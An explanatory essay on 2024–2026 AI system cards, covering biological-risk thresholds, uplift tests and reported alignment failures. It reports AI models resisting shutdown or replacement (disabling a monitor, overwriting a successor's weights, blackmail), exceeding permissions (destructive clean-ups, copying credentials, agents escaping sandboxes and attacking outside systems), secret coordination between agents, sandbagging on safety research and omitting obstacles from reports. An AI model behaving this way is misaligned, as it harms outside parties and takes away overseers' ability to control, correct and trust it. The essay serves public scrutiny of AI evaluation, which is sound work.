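Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the model's card, the new policy put less emphasis on whether tests ruled a threshold in or out, and more on overall risk. That left more to the company's judgement. The tests were also becoming less informative, because Mythos Preview scored near the top of many of them. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and could supply "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts substantial time, but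 still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

In June, Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5*, a joint card for Mythos 5 and the generally available Fable 5. The company treated the new model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Four months earlier, it had said that its best model could give such actors no uplift with novel weapons.

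These statements about Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are the closest official wording to "near-expert uplift", but neither quite supports the phrase. Saving experts time is uplift for people who are already experts. A "well-resourced" group has money and staff but may not include good biologists. Neither statement compares people's scores with and without the model, so neither shows that anyone reached a specialist's level. The trials that made this comparison, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, measured help for novices.

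### Helping a team and replacing its expert

Whether Mythos 5 was below CB-2 depends heavily on the revised wording. Under the earlier wording, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic explained the change in the Claude Opus 4.8 card, dated 28 May 2026, less than two weeks before the Mythos 5 card.

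The two wordings call for different comparisons. If S is the quality of a team's work on some suitable task, they come to roughly this:

- help: S(team with the model) − S(same team without it) is large
- substitution: S(team with the model but no specialist) ≥ S(team with the specialist and no model)

Suppose a team scores 30 without a specialist, 80 with one, and 55 with the model in the specialist's place. The model has helped significantly by adding 25 points, but it has not replaced the specialist. Or suppose a team with a specialist goes from 80 to 95 when it adds the model. The substitution test does not count this gain, although this team may be the most dangerous.

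ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, and that description has some merit. "Significantly help" was not quantified, and a group could get real help with parts of the work without coming near a weapon worse than COVID-19. Evaluators have something more definite to look for when they ask whether a model could do a particular specialist's job.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. In his post *Anthropic Risk Report*, he objected that the new definition covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could contribute to a novel weapon. Anthropic's own findings support him. According to The Next Web, the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. That finding would seem to meet the earlier threshold of "significantly help",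 unless Anthropic meant something weaker by "uplift" than by "help". Either way, the revision changed the meaning of "below CB-2", and any comparison of the February and August verdicts has to account for that.

### Mythos 5.1 and a small group of experts

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, the next model in the line. It based the decision mostly on red teaming, in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and looked for its shortcomings. They found it lacking in strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Its technical guidance was also poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right.

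These are plausible reasons to think that a model cannot replace a leading specialist, who has to choose a promising approach and recognise when it is failing, but they are matters of opinion. An independent review of the published evidence also concluded that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but noted that the decisive evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons and how feasible its suggestions were, so replacing one of them could reverse a majority.

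The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one of the automated tests, in which people and models analyse and design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The models had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The reviewers put the price of a million tokens from Fable 5.1 at $50 and a comparable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times the resources the models had.

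The estimate is rough. Two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750 in wages, which is 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, and counting the processor would lower the ratio further. Equal spending is also not the same as equal effort. But Anthropic could easily check whether the token limit held the model back by raising it and publishing the scores. If the scores levelled off well before a million tokens, the limit did no harm, and if they kept rising, the test understated the model's ability. The reviewers recommended doing this. They were also concerned that they knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since the RNA task, which Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

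The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks comparable to those for other risks. It had given outside organisations a version close to the final Mythos 5.1 to assess risks such as autonomy. Yet the company relied most on subjective evidence, and had become less confident, when judging chemical and biological risks. They wanted an outside body to examine the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

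Their agreement with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring, because they were willing to criticise the company and still found its conclusion more likely. But they worked from the evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish, so they could judge only whether that evidence supported the conclusion. They couldn't judge whether the experts' unpublished findings supported it too. They also thought that evaluation at this level would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

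For less capable models, Anthropic could rely on comparisons. It wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier. It also described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and treated it as CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's transparency site, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 was weaker, and Anthropic considered its uplift limited for actors who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it said it was uncertain here too. Testing the strongest model most thoroughly makes sense, but a mistake about Mythos 5 could carry over into the verdicts on models that Anthropic compared with it.

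### OpenAI's models remain at High

OpenAI continued to treat its main models as High in biology. Its biological testing before release involved outsiders, including SecureBio, which had evaluated ChatGPT agent.

When SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5, the models regularly steered dual-use questions, those useful for both legitimate science and weapons, towards safer answers. SecureBio did not systematically test how well these defences would hold up against a determined attacker. Because of that uncertainty, the models' strong reasoning, and their blind spots on some dual-use topics, it concluded that their potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". SecureBio was not referring to OpenAI's Critical threshold, though that threshold also concerns experts.

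OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers had OpenAI switch off the classifiers that block hazardous biological requests to examine the model more closely. The model was highly capable on all their biology benchmarks and scored higher on three measures than any model they had previously tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the company treated Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as High in biology. Record scores alone did not bring a model to Critical, because answering questions well is different from enabling an expert to create something new.

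OpenAI also sells a line of models for biology and drug development, in which usefulness trades off against safety. It built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further, and the new model exceeded GPT-5.5 in biological ability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. OpenAI rated the new model High, below Critical.

Unlike its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, uses the same trained model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, with no additional training. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the only changes were to what the system will answer and who may use it. Comparing the two systems therefore shows unusually clearly how safeguards affect test results.

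| Test of biological risk knowledge | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score when refusals earn no credit | 63.3% | 78.3% |

OpenAI had developed this test with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that wrote the tasks for its 2024 study, and scored each model on its most common answer from 32 attempts. The two systems use the same model, so GPT-Rosalind-6's 15-point lead reflects a difference in what each system will answer, not greater knowledge of dangerous biology.

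Because refusals might hide some of the model's ability, OpenAI calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is deliberately cautious, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. After similar adjustments, it passed the High threshold on three of four tests. These results place the model at High or above, but they don't measure how far it is from Critical. OpenAI cautioned that the tests cover specific abilities, not the model's full capacity for biological harm.

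The benefits were also considerable. The new system scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5; 37.7% in analysing genomic data, up from 16.7%; and 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists, up from 44.0%. These are OpenAI's own figures, at the largest reasoning budget it tested. Its genomics test used a different configuration from the one customers get.

GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons, but for less clear-cut questions OpenAI relies more on controlling access. An organisation must show that it has a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper control over who can use it. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work such as biodefence. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or other important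 decisions. These barriers look strong against an anonymous novice, but they offer less protection against an expert who already works at an approved laboratory, and the 2026 findings made that kind of user more important.

On the same day, OpenAI published a correction to a biological result in the card for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's score for the model on the World Class Bio test fell from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had web search switched on, while the comparison models had run without it. In September, OpenAI had also published a correction to the card's results on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. The biological correction was too small to affect a rating of High, but it shows that a difference in test set-up can easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

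### New biology tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and again rated both High in biology. It wrote that it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold, and was developing four scenarios to guide its thinking about threats and safeguards.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new tests in the card. They are closer to an expert's work than a multiple-choice exam is.

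For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Since the results are unpublished, the model should not have seen them in training, which avoids a problem OpenAI had struggled with in GPT-4's exam scores. With only 21 results, however, scores are imprecise. If a model predicted 15 correctly, or 71%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50%, no better than chance, to 86%.

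In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new computational methods for predicting properties such as protein stability and enzyme function. OpenAI measures how accurate each method is on data the model has not seen, and separately grades how novel the method is. The company reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. The test is therefore a proxy for the kind of ability in the Critical definition, though a model that is good at developing prediction methods may still be poor at inventing threats.

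An outside firm, Sequitur Research, tested the other route to Critical, in which no human takes part. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results, work that would take several weeks in a real one. It had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from its own mistakes, with no guidance once the run began. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility. A model that could direct automated equipment would weaken the old objection that manual skill is the main obstacle to making a weapon, because it would not depend on a novice's skill. A simulation cannot establish that a model could do this in a real laboratory, since real equipment and cells fail in ways that the simulation's designers may not have included.

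OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to work with a version of the model that had no safety restrictions. They used short and open-ended prompts to try to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, but it quoted the experts' verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel.

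This is the most direct evidence in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra falls short of inventing new threats, but the exercise was not designed to find the model's upper limit. The experts wrote minimal prompts to imitate an adversary who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. The Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would supply ideas, reject poor answers and keep asking for better ones.

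The results were mixed. Thezvi's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that compared with GPT-6 Astra, scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose a little overall on the Critical-level tests. Sequitur found large improvements, whereas SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. OpenAI had not yet decided what result in Sequitur's test would be worrying, so readers could not tell from even a large improvement whether the model was closer to a limit.

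Mowshowitz suspected that the model had recognised the tests and held back (sandbagging). His suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. But sandbagging does not easily explain Sequitur's result, unless the model held back only in some tests. A simpler possibility is that GPT-6.2 Astra had become better at working independently on long tasks without learning much more biology. The published results fit either explanation. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating, though he was not confident.

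### Missing filters and real attempts at misuse

These assessments all concern what a model can do, but the danger also depends on whether the safeguards are running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some safeguards had not been running.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, 186 pages long, covered February to July. In the first, the company had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It had listed many protections against known weapons, including real-time classifiers, rewards for people who found ways around them, and manual vetting of users who received exemptions. The only measure it had listed for novel weapons was continued monitoring of what its models could do.

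In the second report, the rating for known weapons also became "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, attributes the change to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its biological weapons filters were off. It also reports that the company loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models during the year.

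The number of chats is alarming but hard to interpret. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public, and most of their chats probably had nothing to do with biology. But if one in a million had sought dangerous help, 133 such chats would have taken place without the filter that Anthropic had presented as a main protection. The lapse also shows a limit of system cards. A developer can report in a card how many harmful requests its classifiers blocked in a test, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, but readers cannot tell from that whether the company later runs the classifiers on all of its traffic. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a report on its activities as a whole, where a failure of this kind is more likely to surface.

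A month later, Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covered seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse. According to the radio station WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

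These cases provide evidence of demand that no uplift trial can. They do not show how common such attempts are, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found and could not report attempts it missed. They also do not show that the models would have made a difference to the people asking. The users had worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case of misuse involved Fable or the Mythos models, which had made Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 much less clear. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

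## 2024 to 2026: Deception, cyber attack and self-improvement in the cards

The biological findings all concern what a person could do with a model's help. In 2024, developers also began to report what a model tends to do by itself while working on a task, such as lying about its work or getting around a restriction. Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do.

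A capability test should measure the most a model can do, whereas a propensity test should show how it usually behaves. But serious misbehaviour is rare, so evaluators often build a scenario that invites it. The rate they measure in that scenario may be far from the rate in ordinary use.

### Apollo Research's tests of o1

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined o1 for "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing an aim that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. OpenAI summarised the results in its December 2024 system card for o1. Apollo gave the model a goal and let it discover, from files it read along the way, that somebody's plans would interfere with it.

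In one scenario, o1 learned that a program was watching it and that it would be shut down if it acted on its goal. It tried to switch off the program in 5% of runs. In another scenario, it read that a newer model would replace it, and in 2% of runs it tried to overwrite the newer model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with what it took to be its own. When its goal differed from the user's, it manipulated data to further its own goal in 19% of runs.

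Apollo thought these tendencies were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not seem good enough at acting independently. That reason would no longer apply once models became more capable, and Apollo had not designed its tests to measure the risk of catastrophe.

### The blackmail scenario in the Claude Opus 4 card

Anthropic published the best-known result of this kind in May 2025. Testers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

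Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The company reported that when the model had ethical ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them.

TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", which a reader could easily take for something that had happened at Anthropic. The headline omitted that the company was fictional and that the scenario lacked alternatives to blackmail, and the 84% figure means very little without those details.

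Anthropic concluded that the worrying behaviour in its tests did not amount to a major new risk. It said the model had no consistent harmful aims, generally preferred to act safely, and was poor at pursuing harmful aims on its own. The last reason is similar to Apollo's for not worrying about o1.

Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic said that version was too willing to follow harmful instructions and that further training had largely fixed this before release. This disclosure got less attention than the blackmail, but it is better evidence that testing affected the released model.

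### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

By February 2026, the Claude Opus 4.6 card included nearly 70 pages assessing the model's alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what its developer and users want. Anthropic found that the model misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor. But it sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and it was better than its predecessor at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Anthropic judged none of this serious enough to affect the release.

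Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview was even more extensive. *Overview*, an online summary of the card, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions scored on about 30 measures, almost all of which had improved. Earlier versions of the model had broken out of isolated test environments, collected login credentials, sent out data without authorisation and hidden what they had done. The final version did these things far less often, but in about 29% of the audit transcripts the model privately considered whether somebody was testing it.

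### Why recognising a test weakens a good result

A model that recognises a test may behave well because of the test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *t* when it recognises one, and at rate *r* when it takes the situation for real. The evaluators will observe:

observed rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Evaluators want to know how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, this real rate is the observed rate divided by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. An observed rate of 1% then implies a real rate of 1.4% if the model recognises 29% of its tests, but 20% if it recognises 95% of them. Evaluators can therefore tolerate a moderate amount of recognition as long as they know how much there is. However, they usually count only the cases where the model mentions its suspicion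 in its reasoning, and it may recognise other tests too.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares tests affected in this way to exams whose questions the model has already seen in training. It adds that such tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may be careless when it believes that nothing in a toy environment is real. Evaluation awareness therefore casts doubt on both alarming and reassuring results, but a developer that wrongly trusts a reassuring one may release a dangerous model.

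Developers have tried two remedies for models recognising when they are being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and then repeated its behavioural audits. OpenAI has tried to make the tests look more like real work. It takes the start of past conversations or coding tasks, has the new model continue them, and classifies the model's behaviour. For coding tasks, another model simulates the files and tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from a pair, the model wrongly picked the simulated one 42% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

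GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about grading or monitoring in these simulations. It did so far more often in some artificial tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks. The simulations are probably the better guide to everyday behaviour, but because they sample everyday work, they contain few of the extreme situations in which a model might do the most damage.

### The GPT-5.6 card and the attack on Hugging Face

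OpenAI dated the GPT-5.6 card 9 July 2026. Two days later, agents in one of its cyber evaluations began to attack Hugging Face, according to the company's report. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

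The agents ran on experimental models. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. The GPT-5.6 card was about models for customers, so readers could not fairly expect it to predict this attack. But it also described how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved inside OpenAI, and much of that description now reads like a warning.

OpenAI graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or using tricks to get round security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, both in the simulations and in real use by OpenAI's staff. In one case, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. In another case, it searched for hidden login credentials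 and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI attributed the behaviour mostly to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

OpenAI added that the absolute rates were low. That was true of its staff's coding work, but the attack arose from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model retrieves a hidden "flag" to prove that it has broken into a system. OpenAI later built a test from such problems, with a second flag hidden in the equipment around the exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards and at its highest reasoning effort, made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs. Finance.ua gives 48% for what appears to be the same test,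 which would still make the behaviour common under those conditions.

A low rate is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of attacking something it should leave alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The agents in July were not independent, because one that had found a way out could share it with the others.

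The six points at the front of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card did not cover agents working together or the security of OpenAI's own test environments. In September OpenAI published its first results from tests of unwanted communication between agents. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on the ExploitGym test, 43% contained some speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them.

The first of the six points included the assurance that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. The attack on Hugging Face does not disprove this, because the agents ran on other models and the company's systems may not have counted as hardened. Later evidence supports it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest simulated company network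 built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The assurance was probably accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that OpenAI's agents could not break into a real company would have been wrong within days.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious package that Mythos 5 had put on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. After these incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

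To see why such incidents should change the rating, it helps to split the risk into parts:

risk = chance of a harmful action × chance that the controls fail × harm done

A developer can call the risk very low if it believes that the model seldom misbehaves and that its controls would stop the model if it did. The breaches counted against both beliefs, because the models had attacked outsiders and the test environments had not stopped them. The gap between April and July also suggests that such breaches can go unnoticed, or at least unreported, for months. This would have raised the risk even if the models' tendencies were exactly as Anthropic's cards described.

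There is also a case for stopping at "low". The breaches happened in hacking exercises, where the task was to attack a target, so they are weak evidence that the models had hostile aims of their own. Neither rating has a number, so readers can tell that Anthropic became more worried, but not by how much.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical for cyber attack

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI meant that a suitably equipped Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

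On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended in April. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox.

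In biology, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that its models had reached High, but in cyber capability it stated outright that Astra had reached Critical. Cyber capability is easier to establish because the people who maintain a piece of software can confirm that a flaw exists, and testers can try an attack on a copy without hurting anyone. AISI's simulated network provides some outside confirmation. GPT-6 Astra solved it on every run it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra later solved it on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

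Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, monitored all work in which the model used tools, let staff stop that work, and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet these rules. For the public version, it trained the model to refuse advanced requests, such as those to write a working attack that demonstrates a flaw, and reserved fuller access for approved security specialists.

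OpenAI also described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests produced these rates of misbehaviour:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a safety monitor that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round an access error or a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks the equipment around a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
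| Causes an unintended harmful outcome in office tasks, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI could not have trained Astra to pass the tests in the first two rows, because it built them after training had finished. But AISI also tested Astra before its release, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it carried on after AISI had explicitly told it that anything not on a list was off limits.

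Part of the difference may come from what each test measured. AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded. AISI also tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. AISI still considered the attacks a failure to follow instructions. The results suggest that Astra had learned to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's tests, but that this did not carry over reliably to others.

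OpenAI conceded something close to this when it revised the card on 9 September, six days after the release. It added that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research had found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The card's revised summary mentions the limitation, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page, reproduces the original summary, so people who read only that page learn about the improvement but not the limitation.

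OpenAI's simulations of everyday work agreed with its other tests. Across more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing, so a monitor that reads this reasoning may have raised fewer flags partly because the reasoning revealed less.

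OpenAI later found that Astra, when working on safety research, added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. Its researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the first description and about 16% under the second, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought it might find such tasks suspicious and be unwilling to refuse openly.

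### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High for self-improvement

That fault becomes more serious as models do more of the work of building their successors, which OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers under "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

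Such a threshold is hard to test. Anthropic could rule out its own threshold for automated AI research if a model's test scores fell below a cutoff, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that cutoff. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees. These employees knew the work better than any outsider, but their employer wanted to release the model.

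In November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, making it the first model at that level that it had released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not. OpenAI based this partly on five tests, which Mowshowitz quotes from the card:

- finding out why real experiments at OpenAI had failed, using their code and logs
- writing a small program that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip
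- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing
- building models for data competitions and comparing them with reference solutions.

Mowshowitz singled out the score on training a small language model as a huge jump and a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help to being a great help. He thought the five tests were too few to give a full picture but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

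One danger OpenAI described is that a model could corrupt the research on which later decisions depend. It might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each of these actions could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but the errors could weaken the safety measures of future models.

In the same card, OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. This wording puts the similarity before the deterioration, and researchers at the Simula centre have criticised how cards present regressions. Omitting an obstacle is much less serious than faking a result, but researchers who ask a model whether an experiment worked need to know about the obstacles. The card covered the first public model that OpenAI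 considered good enough to speed up its own research substantially.

GPT-6.2 Astra had similar scores to GPT-6 Astra on the alignment tests, but it also showed more evaluation awareness, so its scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside the tests. If it recognised more of the tests, its behaviour elsewhere could have become worse while its scores stayed the same.

### Whether disclosures change releases

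One view is that these findings are candid and useful. Outsiders could not easily have discovered that Astra worked less well on safety research, and Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for publishing it. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, could draw on OpenAI's own evidence when he argued that such surprises were a reason to back off from letting AI improve AI. Officials can also use a company's statements. In a report on misalignment, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, and invited its chief executive, Sam Altman, to join the request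 if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

Critics counter that developers publish alarming findings and then release the model anyway. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after the blackmail tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described the launch of GPT-6 Astra as "shipping a known oversight problem". Disclosing a problem can also make a release look more responsible than it is, because the company appears to have the problem under control.

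Findings have now stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Because cancelling a flagship product weeks before its launch is expensive, this is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can affect its decisions.

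Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Like the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, this is a failure to inform users properly about the work, though it may have been much less severe. OpenAI had also said it would look for the cause and train later models to behave better. But Jain described the standard only in general terms, so an outsider cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it easily or barely, or whether OpenAI had changed it.

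## What a system card contains at the end of 2026

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, the day it released the models. The card is a set of linked web pages with a PDF version. Like other current cards, it contains measurements, such as the share of attacks that a model refused, and judgements, such as the decision that a model has reached a threshold. It also contains descriptions of what the company does and promises about what it will do. Outside readers can sometimes repeat a measurement and can always dispute a judgement, but they have to take most descriptions on trust and wait to see whether the company keeps its promises.

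### The GPT-6.2 card, part by part

The card begins with a change log, where OpenAI describes edits it makes after publication. It was already editing the card on the first day. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had reworded a passage on AI self-improvement, in his paraphrase from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He thought the two versions were close enough, but the difference would matter to a reader who wants to hold a company to its forecasts. In its log entries for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI states what it clarified or removed but doesn't reprint the old text, so anyone who wants a card's original wording needs a saved copy.

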